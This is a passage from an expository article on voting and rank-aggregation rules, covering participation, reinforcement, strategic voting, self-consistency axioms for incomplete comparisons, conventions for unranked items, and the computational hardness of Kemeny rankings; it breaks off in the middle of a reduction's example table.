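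Judged by the whole ranking, however, the three voters have gained, because the old ranking was at distance 2 from their ballot and the new one is at distance 1. Joining the vote never moves the ranking further from the newcomers' ballot. The old ranking was at least as close to the other voters as the new one, so the new ranking can replace it only if it is at least as close to the newcomers. Kemeny's rule therefore satisfies participation when used to produce a ranking but violates it when used to elect a winner.

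Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with four or more alternatives, no rule that always elects the Condorcet winner can satisfy the winner version. Borda's rule satisfies it, since a ballot with a above b adds more to a's score than to b's. Minimax satisfies it in part, since an extra voter who ranks the winner first cannot make it lose. That ballot reduces each of the winner's defeats by one vote, and no other alternative's worst defeat can shrink by more than one.

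Reinforcement divides the rules in the same way. Young and Levenglick showed that a rule can satisfy both reinforcement and the Condorcet criterion only if it outputs rankings, and that Kemeny's rule is essentially the only one that does. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (2012) gives examples in which Copeland and Ranked Pairs violate reinforcement. In the Copeland example, two groups of voters each produce the ranking a, b, c, d, e, but their pooled ballots produce b, a, c, d, e. In the Ranked Pairs example, both groups produce a, b, c, d, but their pooled ballots produce b, c, d, a, which moves a from first to last.

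These examples also show that no model with independent voters can make Copeland's rule or Ranked Pairs the maximum likelihood estimate, so neither rule can be defended the way Young defended Kemeny's. If ballots are independent given the true ranking, the probability of the pooled ballots is the product of the probabilities for the two groups. A ranking that is most likely for each group must then be most likely for both together.

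### Strategic voting

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that any rule that always elects a single winner, and can elect any of at least three candidates, is either a dictatorship or open to strategic voting. All seven rules are open to strategic voting, and in the 24-voter example a small amount of it can change the winner.

Under Kemeny's rule y wins, which is the worst outcome for a voter with the ranking p, q, x, y. If this voter reports x, p, q, y instead, the margins of p and q over x each fall from 6 to 4. Keeping x over y now means overriding majority margins that total 8 instead of 12, and x wins.

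Minimax, Ranked Pairs and the Schulze method all elect x, the last choice of the four voters who rank the options y, p, q, x. If two of these voters report p, y, q, x instead, the margin of y over p falls from 8 to 4 and all three rules elect p. Borda's rule elects y, whose margins add up to 6, while p's add up to 0. If four of the five voters who rank the options q, p, x, y put p first, p's total rises to 8 and p wins instead of y, their last choice.

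### The criteria side by side

| Criterion | Kemeny | Slater | Ranked Pairs | Schulze | Minimax | Copeland | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Extended Condorcet | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Strong Condorcet | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Arrow's independence | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Local independence | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
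| Monotonicity | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Independence of clones | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Participation (winner) | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Reinforcement (winner) | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Reinforcement (ranking) | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Immune to strategy | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |

Some criteria overlap and others matter only for certain uses, so counting how many each rule satisfies is a poor way to choose between them. For electing one person, I think Ranked Pairs is better than Kemeny's rule because it is independent of clones, and the reinforcement property it lacks concerns whole rankings. For producing a ranking from several independent sources, reinforcement matters more and clones are often less of a concern.

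### How often the rules disagree

The six rules that satisfy the Condorcet criterion can elect different winners only when there is no Condorcet winner. Ties aside, Kemeny's rule, Ranked Pairs and the Schulze method all resolve a cycle of three alternatives by overriding the majority with the smallest margin. By the extended Condorcet criterion, alternatives outside the top group (the smallest group whose members all beat every alternative outside it) don't affect which member of the group wins. These three rules can therefore elect different winners only if the top group has at least four members.

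Ding and colleagues counted the elections without a Condorcet winner in four collections. *BallotRank* (2026) did the same for ranked-choice elections in the United States and council elections in Scotland.

| Elections | Number | No Condorcet winner | Average voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Voting website | 974 | 205 (21%) | 9 |
| CIVS, an online polling service | 22,477 | 6,050 (27%) | 27 |
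| Political elections in the PrefLib database | 364 | 1 (0.3%) | 44,578 |
| Otis's 2022 collection | 458 | 2 (0.4%) | 74,840 |
| United States | 538 | 2 (0.4%) | – |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) | – |

In large political elections, the choice among these six rules almost never affects who wins. In small online polls, it could matter in up to about a quarter of cases, partly because exact ties are common when few people vote, and a tie is enough to prevent a Condorcet winner.

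Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, looked at rankings from outside politics. For example, they treated each stage of the Tour de France as a voter who ranks the riders, and each day's Spotify chart as a voter who ranks the songs. From each of 12 datasets they drew 500 elections with 15 candidates and 30 voters. Overall, 86% of the elections had a Condorcet winner, but only 37% did when the "voters" were measures of quality of life in different cities. In another 8% of all elections, some candidate was unbeaten but tied with at least one other.

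When a Condorcet winner existed (a candidate who beats each of the others head-to-head), Borda's rule elected that candidate 88% of the time, no more often than plurality voting. Across all elections, Borda and plurality chose the same winner least often (74%), and instant-runoff voting and plurality with a runoff did so most often (96%). When there was no Condorcet winner, agreement fell by 27 to 48 percentage points for every pair of rules except instant-runoff and plurality with a runoff, which still agreed 82% of the time. Most of the agreement between voting rules therefore comes from elections with a Condorcet winner.

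Boehmer and Schaar included Kemeny's rule when they compared whole rankings, but not when they compared winners. They measured the correlation between the positions two rules gave the candidates, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Only Kemeny's, Borda's and Copeland's rules had average correlations above 0.5 with one another. For weekly rankings of boxers, where the voters nearly agreed, the correlation between Kemeny's and Copeland's rules was 0.98. For the city data, most pairs of rules produced unrelated rankings, and even these three rules were only weakly correlated. Earlier studies had found much closer agreement, but with fewer candidates and far more voters. The choice of rule is likely to matter much more for a complete ranking of many alternatives from a few sources than for a mayoral election.

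Schulze cites a 2009 study by Wright in which minimax and the Schulze method agreed in almost 99% of cases. In his own simulations, which used a million cases for each number of alternatives, the two always agreed more than 90% of the time, and 99.2% of the time with 100 alternatives. He also included Ranked Pairs and a related method called River. With 100 alternatives, every other pair among the four methods agreed in only 12% to 22% of cases. All four elect a Condorcet winner whenever one exists, so at most about 12% of those cases can have had one. The electorates in those cases were much more divided than any in the political data.

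*Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (Darlington, 2018) reports that minimax and the Schulze method disagreed in 12,354 of 100,000 simulated elections. But that number includes elections in which only one method produced a tie. The Schulze method tied 10,157 times and minimax twice, so they chose different winners in about 2,200 elections, or 2%. Copeland's rule tied in 97,619 elections, which suggests that nearly all the simulated elections contained majority cycles.

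How we measure the size of a victory can matter as much as the choice between two rules. When voters may leave candidates tied or unranked, we can use either the margin or the number of votes for the winning side. A victory by 40 to 10 has a larger margin than one by 45 to 35, but fewer winning votes. In the CIVS polls without a Condorcet winner, Ding and colleagues found that the margin and winning-votes versions of minimax chose different winners 9% of the time. In the 2021 election for Ward 2 of the Minneapolis City Council, the margin version selects Arab and the winning-votes version selects Worlobah.

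## What to do when many comparisons are missing

The voters in the previous section ranked every alternative. When voters leave many pairs uncompared, an alternative's record also depends on which others it was compared with. The example from Chebotarev and Shamis mentioned earlier has two voters, four candidates and three comparisons. One voter put X2 and X3 above X4, and the other put X1 above X3.

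Slater's and Kemeny's rules both select the three rankings that reverse none of these results:

- X1, X2, X3, X4
- X2, X1, X3, X4
- X1, X3, X2, X4

X1 beat X3, and X2 and X3 each beat X4. Chebotarev and Shamis think the only right ranking is X1, X2, X3, X4. X1 and X2 have one win each, but X1 belongs above X2 because it beat X3, which itself beat X4. X2 belongs above X3 because both beat X4, but X3 also lost to X1.

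The data are admittedly extremely poor, but a simple count gives the same answer. If each of the three rankings is equally likely to be the true one, X1 is above X2 with probability two thirds, and X2 is above X3 with the same probability. Choosing the more likely order for each pair then gives the ranking X1, X2, X3, X4.

A defender of Slater's rule could say that the whole set of three rankings is the answer, since it shows what the voters left open. Chebotarev and Shamis reply that someone usually has to choose a single ranking to act on. The rejected rankings then no longer matter, so the chosen one has to make sense by itself.

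### Better results against stronger opponents

They turn this reasoning into two axioms. Self-Consistency requires that X_i not rank below X_j if X_i did at least as well against opponents that were at least as strong. If any of X_i's results or opponents was also better, X_i must rank above X_j. The axiom is called Self-Consistency because the ranking being tested also determines which opponents count as strong.

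Formally, take any ranking, with or without ties, and write X_k ≥ X_l if it places X_k at least as high as X_l. As before, r_ik is the advantage of i over k in one comparison. The result of X_i against X_k is at least as strong as the result of X_j against X_l if

r_ik ≥ r_jl, r_ki ≤ r_lj and X_k ≥ X_l.

A result is stronger than another if at least one of the three relations is strict. Self-Consistency applies when we can match the results of X_i one-to-one with those of X_j so that each result of X_i is at least as strong as its partner. It then requires X_i ≥ X_j, with X_i strictly higher if any of its results is stronger than its partner.

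This condition only covers alternatives with the same number of comparisons. Self-Consistent Monotonicity extends it to unequal numbers by letting us first set aside some of X_i's maximal wins (the best result the scale allows) and some of X_j's maximal losses. If the remaining results match as before, X_i must again rank at least as high as X_j, and strictly higher if we set anything aside.

Applied to the two voters, the second axiom leaves only one ranking:

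1. X1 has only a win and X4 has only losses, so X1 is above X4.
2. X2 and X3 both beat X4, and X3 has an extra loss, so X2 is above X3.
3. Suppose X4 were at least as high as X3. X1 would then be above X3 as well. We could match X3's loss to X1 with X4's loss to X3, and X3's loss would be to the stronger opponent. That leaves a win for X3 and a loss for X4, so X3 would have to be above X4, which contradicts the assumption. Hence X3 is above X4.
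4. X1 beat X3 and X2 beat X4, so X1 is above X2.

Self-Consistency alone would rule out the order X2, X1, X3, X4 but not the order X1, X3, X2, X4, because it gives no way to compare X2, which has one result, with X3, which has two.

### Why rules without ties fail

No rule that always returns rankings without ties satisfies Self-Consistency. The proof uses three players in a cycle, where X1 beats X2, X2 beats X3 and X3 beats X1.

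In the ranking X1, X2, X3, last-placed X3 beat first-placed X1 and lost to second-placed X2. X1 beat second-placed X2 and lost to last-placed X3. Both of X3's results are stronger than X1's, so X3 should be above X1. The same argument rules out X2, X3, X1 and X3, X1, X2.

The ranking X1, X3, X2 also fails, because it places X2 below X1 even though X2 has the stronger results. X2 beat the second-placed player, X3, and lost to the first-placed player, X1, while X1 beat the third-placed player, X2, and lost to the second-placed player, X3. The two remaining rankings fail in the same way, and only a three-way tie passes.

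No comparison is missing here, so this result isn't really about missing data. It shows that the axiom rules out breaking a tie between identical records, even by drawing lots. A competition that must award a single trophy will sometimes have to violate the axiom. For most other uses, the obvious remedy is to allow ties, and results about rules that allow them are more informative.

### Why most optimisation rules still fail with ties

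Some of the functions C1 to C6 must be changed before they can handle ties. For example, if a win scores one point and a loss scores none, a tie between all alternatives would always be optimal under C3 and C6, because it reverses no one's preference. Chebotarev and Shamis changed the functions so that they also penalise ties. In C3, the penalty for a tie is half the penalty for a reversal.

The repaired versions of Kemeny's and Slater's rules still fail because they depend only on the order in which a ranking places each compared pair. If two rankings order every compared pair the same way, either both are optimal or neither is. In the two-voter example, X1 and X2 were never compared, so swapping them does not change the order of any compared pair. These rules therefore cannot select X1, X2, X3, X4 without also selecting X2, X1, X3, X4. Most of Crow's rules for balancing upsets fail for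 the same reason.

Rules that weight each result by distance use more information, but the useful part cancels out. With p_i again standing for the position of X_i, the distances for the three results add up to

(p_1 − p_3) + (p_2 − p_4) + (p_3 − p_4) = p_1 + p_2 − 2p_4.

Raising X3 shortens the distance of its loss by as much as it lengthens the distance of its win, so p_3 cancels out of the total. Swapping X1 and X2 also leaves the total unchanged. The followed distance is 5 places for both (X1, X2, X3, X4) and (X2, X1, X3, X4), but 4 for (X1, X3, X2, X4), so C4 and C5 reject only the last ranking. The remaining distance-weighted version of Crow's rules doesn't help either, because there is nothing to balance in a ranking without upsets.

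Chebotarev and Shamis then proposed a rule of their own, which they call β-least-squares. It selects the ranking, possibly with ties, that minimises

sum over all comparisons of (r_ij − β(p_i − p_j))²,

where the positive number β sets how large an advantage one step in the ranking should represent. If β is small, the rule orders alternatives by wins minus losses, as C4 does, but the squares can separate alternatives with equal totals. For the two voters, the squared distances add up to 2² + 2² + 1² = 9 for X1, X2, X3, X4 and 1² + 3² + 1² = 11 when X1 and X2 swap places. A tie between X1 and X2 gives 9.5. The rule therefore finds the right ranking here.

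It fails in larger examples. Suppose each pair of n players meets once, except that X1 never meets X2 or X4, and X2 never meets X3. The player with the lower number wins every game. X1 and X2 have the same number of wins and no losses. They faced the same opponents, except that X1 beat X3 and X2 beat X4. Because X3 is better than X4, Self-Consistency requires X1 to be ranked above X2.

Placing X1 above X2 instead of tying them reduces the sum of squared distances by 0.5 in the games against X3 and X4, but adds 0.5 for each of the n − 4 opponents that both have beaten. With five players the two effects cancel. With six or more the tie is better, whatever the value of β, even though it doesn't reflect the one difference between X1 and X2.

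### Generalised row sums

Chebotarev had already proposed a scoring method that satisfies both axioms. The row sum of an alternative is its wins minus its losses. The generalised row sum corrects this for the strength of the opponents, which it measures by their own generalised row sums. The scores solve the equations

x_i = sum over i's comparisons of [r_ik + ε(x_k − x_i + r_ik × m × n)],

where k is the opponent, m is the number of voters and n the number of alternatives. A win has r_ik = 1 and a loss has r_ik = −1. The term x_k − x_i adds to the value of a result against a stronger opponent and subtracts from one against a weaker opponent. The number ε controls how large this correction is. The product m × n keeps the scores equal to the ordinary row sums when nothing is missing.

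If ε is too large, beating a very weak opponent could reduce a player's score. Chebotarev and Shamis call ε reasonable if a maximal win never counts against an alternative and a maximal loss never counts in its favour. This holds when ε is between 0 and 1/(m(n − 2)), which is ¼ for two voters and four candidates. With ε = ¼, a win is worth 1 + ¼ × 2 × 4 = 3 before the correction, and the equations are

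- x_1 = 3 + ¼(x_3 − x_1)
- x_2 = 3 + ¼(x_4 − x_2)
- x_3 = 3 − 3 + ¼(x_4 − x_3) + ¼(x_1 − x_3)
- x_4 = −3 − 3 + ¼(x_2 − x_4) + ¼(x_3 − x_4)

Their only solution is the last column of this table, which also gives the value of each result after the correction.

| Candidate | Wins | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | over X3: 40/17 | – | 40/17 ≈ 2.35 |
| X2 | over X4: 28/17 | – | 28/17 ≈ 1.65 |
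| X3 | over X4: 36/17 | to X1: −40/17 | −4/17 ≈ −0.24 |
| X4 | – | to X2: −28/17, to X3: −36/17 | −64/17 ≈ −3.76 |

The order is X1, X2, X3, X4, as the axiom requires. X1's win is worth more than X2's because X3 has a higher score than X4.

In this example, every positive ε gives the same order. At ε = 0 the scores are the row sums 1, 1, 0 and −2, which tie X1 and X2. Csató (2018) notes in *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons* that a very large ε leads to the least-squares ranking, the method behind HodgeRank. Least-squares scores of 1, 0, 0 and −1 fit all three results exactly, so X2 and X3 tie. X3's loss to X1 does not place it below X2, because the loss matches the gap of 1 between the scores of X1 and X3. Least squares satisfies Self-Consistency, but this tie violates Self-Consistent Monotonicity, since X3 has the same win as X2 and an extra loss.

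The proof that generalised row sums satisfy the stronger axiom is short. Suppose X_i has the better record in the sense of the axiom but the lower score, and subtract X_j's equation from X_i's. A result of X_i against X_k and its matching result of X_j against X_l contribute

(1 + εmn)(r_ik − r_jl) + ε(x_k − x_l) + ε(x_j − x_i)

to x_i − x_j. The first term is not negative because X_i's result is at least as good, and neither is the second, because its opponent is at least as strong. The third is positive by assumption. Any extra wins for X_i or losses for X_j contribute nothing negative if ε is reasonable. So x_i − x_j cannot be negative, which contradicts the assumption. The strict part follows in the same way.

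In *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation*, Chebotarev and Shamis (1997) prove that, for complete comparisons, a scoring method satisfies Self-Consistency if and only if its scores solve a system of equations of this kind, built from a monotone function.

### From the discrete problem to the scores

Generalised row sums and β-least-squares are closely related, although only one of them passes. A ranking of four alternatives without ties gives them the positions −3, −1, 1 and 3 in some order. These always sum to 0 and their squares always sum to 20, so the 24 rankings are 24 points on a sphere. As mentioned earlier, the continuous version of the problem allows every point on the sphere. At its minimum, the values y_i satisfy

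λy_i = sum over i's comparisons of [βr_ik + β²(y_k − y_i)],

where λ is the multiplier that keeps the point on the sphere. Dividing by λ gives the generalised row sum equations with ε = β²/λ, apart from a factor that is the same for every alternative.

Chebotarev and Shamis attribute the discrete version's failure to its discreteness, since the continuous version passes. A ranking can only place one alternative above, below or level with another, so when an alternative's advantage is small, level is the closest fit. Scores can represent even a tiny advantage as a tiny difference.

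This explanation fits the failure of β-least-squares better than the failures of the other methods. Rules that use only the direction of each paired comparison fail because they ignore the strength of the opponents. Chebotarev and Shamis also show that a discrete optimisation can satisfy the axiom. If x_i are the generalised row sums and α is a small enough positive number, the ranking that maximises the sum of x_i p_i − αp_i² orders the alternatives exactly by x_i and ties those with equal scores. They call this artificial, since the scores already determine the ranking, and knew of no proper discrete method that satisfies the axiom.

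### Scores that still miss the opposition

Many familiar scores also fail. In *Preference fusion when the number of alternatives exceeds two*, Chebotarev and Shamis give an example with nine judges and four alternatives, numbered 1 to 4. Three judges prefer 1 to 2, three consider 1 and 3 equal, and three consider 2 and 4 equal. No judge has compared 3 with 4, but 3 was judged equal to 1, which was preferred to 2, and 4 was judged equal to 2, so 3 should probably rank above 4.

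A method that scores each judge's ballot separately and then adds up the scores cannot place 3 above 4. The judges who compared 1 with 2 did not mention 3 or 4, so both get the same score from those ballots. On the other six ballots, 3 and 4 are each tied with another alternative three times and unmentioned three times, so their totals must be the same. Chebotarev and Shamis conclude that no such method satisfies Self-Consistent Monotonicity when comparisons are missing, although some, such as Borda's rule, do on complete ballots. Generalised row sums use all the comparisons at once and place 3 above 4. With the largest reasonable ε, the gap between 3 and 4 is one seventh of the gap between 1 and 2.

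A method that accounts for opponents' strength can still violate the axiom when comparisons are missing. In Wei's method, each alternative's score is proportional to the total score of the opponents it has beaten, with half credit for draws. A loss therefore adds nothing, just like a game that was never played. If two players both beat the same opponent and drew with the same other opponent, they get equal scores even if one of them also lost a game. Wei's method satisfies the axiom when every pair has been compared, because a player with an extra loss then has one fewer win.

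### Does the axiom ask for too much?

The most serious challenge to Self-Consistency is Csató's proof that no scoring method can satisfy both it and independence of irrelevant matches when there are four or more players. Independence of irrelevant matches requires that the order of two players not depend on a match between two others. It is weaker than Arrow's independence because the two players' own matches against others can still affect that order. Row sums satisfy this condition.

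The proof needs only four games. X1 plays X2, X2 plays X3, X3 plays X4 and X4 plays X1. All the games are draws except that X4 beats X3.

- X1 and X3 played the same two opponents. Both drew with X2, but X1 drew with X4 and X3 lost, so X1 is above X3.
- X4 and X2 also had the same opponents. Both drew with X1, but X4 beat X3 and X2 drew, so X4 is above X2.
- Suppose X2 is at least as high as X1. Then X4 is above X3. X1 and X2 both drew all their games, but X1's opponents, X2 and X4, are stronger than X2's, which are X1 and X3. So X1 must be above X2 after all.

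If X3 beats X4 instead, X2 ranks above X1 by the same argument with the players' roles exchanged. The order of X1 and X2 therefore depends on the game between X3 and X4, which violates independence.

Csató considers Self-Consistency the harder of the two to dispute. Chess organisers seem to agree, since they often break ties by adding up the scores of each player's opponents, which lets games between other players affect a player's rank. In a Swiss-system tournament, a player with weaker opponents can score the same number of points more easily. The conflict disappears when all pairs meet equally often, because nobody then has an easier schedule.

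When schedules differ, Csató offers two compromises. One keeps full independence but weakens Self-Consistency, so the same results against stronger opponents need not lead to a higher place. Row sums satisfy this weaker form, but it allows row sums to tie X1 and X2 in the two-voter example. The other keeps Self-Consistency and requires independence only for certain groups. If every member of a group has met each outsider equally often, games inside the group must not affect the order of the outsiders, and games between outsiders must not affect the order inside the group. Generalised row sums and least squares satisfy this version. In the four-game example, X3 and X4 don't form such a group, because X1 has played X4 but not X3.

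Self-Consistency can also be too weak to exclude a ranking that isn't sensible. In another of Csató's examples, six players sit in a ring and each plays both neighbours. X1 beats X6, X3 beats X4, and the other four games are draws. The axiom accepts a ranking with X5 first, X4 and X6 tied next, then X1 and X3 tied, and X2 last. This puts both winners below both losers. The ranking is self-consistent because the losers drew with X5, the strongest player in the ranking, while the winners drew with X2, the weakest. Self-Consistent Monotonicity does not exclude it either, because we can set aside extra wins and losses but not draws.

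Another objection is that small differences may deserve a tie. In the two-voter example, X1's lead over X2 depends on one voter's opinion that X3 is better than X4. Without that opinion, X1 and X2 would have equivalent records, and if the voter held the opposite opinion, X2 would lead. A tie would be reasonable here, but both axioms rule it out whenever one record is better in the sense they define. Chebotarev and Shamis answer that if we must choose one alternative, even a small advantage is worth using. This is convincing when a choice is unavoidable, but less so for a published ranking, where readers may take any difference in rank seriously. Publishing the scores with the ranking partly solves this problem, because they show how small a lead is.

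When no comparisons are missing, generalised row sums equal the ordinary row sums for every ε, so they rank alternatives as Borda's rule does and can put another alternative above a Condorcet winner. Someone who prefers Kemeny's rule for complete ballots would have to accept a different principle to use generalised row sums for incomplete ones.

### What an unranked item means

Everything so far treats a missing comparison as no information, but leaving an item off a ballot can mean several things. In *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets*, Romano, Coraggio and colleagues (2026) compare three conventions for interpreting omitted items under Kemeny's approach, allowing ties both on the ballots and in the result.

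| Convention | A ranked item against an unranked one | Two unranked items | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | no information | no information | the voter never evaluated the missing items |
| Tied for last | the ranked item wins | a tie | leaving an item out is itself a judgement |
| Last, unordered | the ranked item wins | no information | the voter picked favourites from a full list |

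The last two conventions treat the first voter as ranking X1 last, although that voter knows nothing about X1. They also treat the second voter as preferring X3 to X2, merely because that voter didn't know X2. If the result must not contain ties, both conventions give X3, X2, X4 in that order, with X1 anywhere. This puts X3 above X2, the opposite of what Self-Consistent Monotonicity requires. Ignoring unranked items avoids these invented preferences, but brings back the three rankings that Slater's rule could not separate. Kemeny's approach ignores the strength of opponents under all of the conventions.

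"Tied for last" and "last, unordered" differ only on pairs where a voter ranked neither item. In Kemeny's distance with ties, separating two items that a voter tied adds one unit to the distance, while reversing two items that a voter ordered adds two. Under "tied for last", each voter who ranked neither item therefore adds one unit if the result separates them. If the result cannot contain ties, this adds the same amount to every possible ranking, so the two conventions give the same result. If ties are allowed, "tied for last" favours tying items that few voters ranked, regardless of how those voters ranked them.

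A European survey from 2001 shows the effect. In it, 12,765 respondents named the three sources, out of seven, that they would trust most to explain the reasons for a major disaster. Each left four sources unranked, so 6 of the 21 pairs on every ballot are ties under one convention and blank under the other. Romano and colleagues looked for the best result with exactly three groups. The last two columns of the table give its average agreement with the respondents under each convention, where 1 is perfect.

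| Result | Agreement, "tied for last" | Agreement, "last, unordered" |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists; then environmental groups and doctors; then journalists, consumer groups, government and companies | 0.474 | 0.432 |
| Scientists, environmental groups and doctors; then journalists, consumer groups and government; then companies | 0.397 | 0.449 |

The "tied for last" convention puts the four least chosen sources in one group, while "last, unordered" singles out companies as the least trusted. The second seems more informative, because the respondents never said that the sources they left out were equally trustworthy. If the result is restricted to an ordered top three, with the rest tied, both conventions give scientists, environmental groups and doctors.

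In the Eurovision Song Contest, jurors may not rank their own country's song. Romano and colleagues ignored the missing song, since placing it last would mean that the jurors considered it the worst. They computed the best top-ten list for each of 18 shows from 2016 to 2022. The computed list had the same winner as the jury points in 16 shows, and it shared eight to ten songs with the jury's top ten.

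The choice matters far more for sparse data. The MovieLens collection contains about a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users, which is only 4.5% of all possible ratings. No user had rated both films in 18% of the pairs. These are the first five places in the top-ten lists under two conventions:

| Place | Unrated films ignored | Unrated films tied for last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *The Godfather* | *American Beauty* |
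| 2 | *The Shawshank Redemption* | *Star Wars* (Episode IV) |
| 3 | *Schindler's List* | *Star Wars* (Episode V) |
| 4 | *Star Wars* (Episode IV) | *Saving Private Ryan* |
| 5 | *The Usual Suspects* | *The Silence of the Lambs* |

Only four films appear in both top tens. The ten under "tied for last" are the ten films with the most ratings, so this convention mainly measures how many people had seen a film. Ignoring unrated films doesn't remove the influence of popularity, since each pair counts once for every user who rated both films. One benefit is that a few enthusiastic users can't lift an obscure film into the top ten. The ten films with the highest average ratings all had very few ratings, and none of them appears in either list.

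The "tied for last" list had an average agreement of 0.92 with the users, but most of this agreement comes from films that users had not seen. The convention ties those films on each user's ballot, and the result ties all but ten films, so the high average does not show near-unanimity. For the other list, agreement on the pairs that users had rated was 0.30.

The result was even more extreme in a sushi survey, where each of 5,000 respondents scored 10 of 100 kinds of sushi and the task was to sort all 100 into five groups. Treating each respondent's unscored kinds as tied for last put the four kinds scored by the most people alone in the first four groups and the other 96 in the last. Ignoring the unscored kinds gave groups of 44, 53, 1, 1 and 1.

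Romano and colleagues write that the conventions still deserve a separate comparison. They compare "last, unordered" with "tied for last" only in the disaster survey, and they have no independent standard for judging which result is better. For films and sushi the decision is still fairly clear, because people who have not tried something have expressed no opinion about it. It is harder when a ballot does not record whether the voter considered the missing items, since a blank could mean either rejection or lack of knowledge.

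## How hard it is to find the best ranking

Generalised row sums and least-squares scores come from solving n linear equations, which a computer does almost instantly for a few hundred alternatives. There is no similarly fast method for Kemeny's and Slater's rules. Scoring one ranking of 20 alternatives means checking only 190 pairs, but there are about 2.4 quintillion possible rankings. A computer that scored a billion rankings per second would need 77 years to try them all, or about 490 million years with 25 alternatives.

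These figures show only that trying every ranking is a bad method. Better methods skip most of the rankings, so the difficulty of the problem depends on whether any method is fast on every possible table of comparisons.

### What NP-hard means

Computer scientists usually call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. Adding up Borda scores is fast in this sense, but trying all n! rankings is not, because n! eventually exceeds every fixed power of n.

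Complexity theory deals with yes-or-no questions, so we ask whether some ranking has a cost of at most b, instead of asking for the best ranking. If the answer is yes, any such ranking is a short proof, because we can quickly calculate its cost. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose yes answers have short proofs that we can check quickly, although finding one may be slow.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give fast methods for every problem in NP. If it also belongs to NP, it is NP-complete. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem or proved that no NP-hard problem has one.

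We prove that a new problem is NP-hard by showing how to translate every case of a known NP-hard problem into a case of the new one. This translation, called a reduction, must be fast, so that a fast method for the new problem would also give us a fast method for the old one.

### Turning arrows into ballots

*Voting schemes for which it can be difficult to tell who won* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) gave the first proof that Kemeny's rule is hard to compute. The proof uses feedback arc set, a problem already known to be hard, in which we must find the fewest arrows to reverse so that a graph has no cycles. Kemeny's rule solves this problem for the majority graph, so the proof only has to show how to construct ballots that have any given graph as their majority graph.

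McGarvey's construction from the first section turns each arrow of a graph into two ballots, so a graph with 30 arrows becomes 60 ballots. Each pair joined by an arrow gets a margin of 2 in the arrow's direction and every other pair ties, so the Kemeny ranking reverses as few arrows as possible.

The proof depends on those ties, which cannot occur when an odd number of voters rank without ties. The majority graph is then a tournament, so an arrow joins every pair, including pairs that the original graph left unconnected. These unwanted arrows can form additional cycles.

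If the number of voters is unlimited, we can get around this by copying every ballot many times and adding one extra ballot. The extra ballot breaks each tie by a single vote, and the copying makes the margins on the original arrows too large for these single votes to outweigh. This doesn't help with Slater's rule, which counts all arrows equally. Nor does it help when the number of voters is small and fixed, because no margin can be larger than the number of voters.

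In 1992 Bang-Jensen and Thomassen asked whether feedback arc set is still NP-hard on tournaments, and the question stayed open for 14 years. Ailon, Charikar and Newman found a randomised reduction, and Noga Alon made it deterministic in 2006. At about the same time, *Computing Slater Rankings Using Similarities Among Candidates* (Conitzer, 2005) gave a more direct reduction.

Conitzer's proof uses sets of similar candidates, meaning that each candidate outside the set either beats all of its members or loses to all of them. Unlike clones, similar candidates need not be next to each other on the ballots. At least one Slater ranking keeps such a set together. Suppose a ranking splits the set into an upper and a lower part with outsiders in between. If at least half of those outsiders beat the set, we can move the upper part down below them without increasing the number of reversals. Otherwise,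 we can move the lower part up above them.

A block of M similar candidates therefore behaves like one candidate with extra weight. Putting two such blocks in the wrong order reverses M × M arrows. Blocks make some arrows count more than others, which a plain tournament otherwise can't do.

### Few voters, many alternatives

Most elections have many voters and few candidates. In *Rank aggregation methods for the Web* (2001), Dwork, Kumar and colleagues studied the opposite case: combining the results of several search engines, each of which ranks hundreds of pages. At least 24 general-purpose search engines existed at the time. Hardness proofs that need a huge number of ballots have little bearing on this task, so the researchers asked how hard the problem is with a small, fixed number of ballots.

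With only one ballot, the best ranking is the ballot itself. With two, any ranking contradicts exactly one of them on each pair they order differently, so every ranking that keeps the order of the pairs they agree on is optimal, including the ballots themselves.

Dwork and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard even with four ballots, and Biedl, Brandenburg and Deng later corrected a small error in the proof. Peters explains the result with an observation by Bachmeier and others that splitting every arrow of a graph in two doesn't change the minimum number of reversals needed to break all cycles. Each arrow from x to y gets its own new alternative e in the middle, so it becomes one arrow from x to e and another from e to y. Reversing either of these breaks the same cycles as reversing the original arrow.

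Four voters are enough for any graph of this kind. One way to write their ballots is as follows:

- Voter 1 lists each original alternative, followed at once by the midpoints of the arrows that leave it.
- Voter 2 lists these groups in reverse order and reverses the midpoints within each group, but keeps the original alternative at its head.
- Voters 3 and 4 do the same with the arrows that arrive at each alternative, and put the original alternative at the bottom of its group.

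The first two voters agree only that each alternative ranks above the midpoints of its outgoing arrows. The other two agree only that each alternative ranks below the midpoints of its incoming arrows. Together, the four voters produce a margin of 2 on every half-arrow and ties elsewhere.

Adding two exactly opposite ballots changes no margin, so hardness for four voters implies hardness for six, eight and every larger even number. Proofs for odd numbers came later. In 2019 Bachmeier and others showed that seven ballots can produce a variant of Conitzer's tournaments, which proved hardness for seven, nine and every larger odd number. This left three and five open. Three voters cannot produce some of Conitzer's tournaments, so a proof for three needed a new tournament.

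Dwork and colleagues noted 25 years ago that the case of three voters was open. In July 2026, Peters and Madarasi (2026, *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*) independently proved that it is NP-hard. Finding a Kemeny ranking is therefore easy with one or two voters and NP-hard with any larger fixed number.

### Peters's reduction

The old problem in Peters's proof is maximum cut. Given a set of vertices, some of them joined by edges, we must divide the vertices into a left side and a right side so that as many edges as possible run between the sides. Such edges are "cut". In a triangle, for example, at most two of the three edges can be cut.

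To represent a vertex, Peters needed a small election with exactly two best rankings, one for each side. Three voters and six alternatives provide it:

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, E, F, B, C, D |
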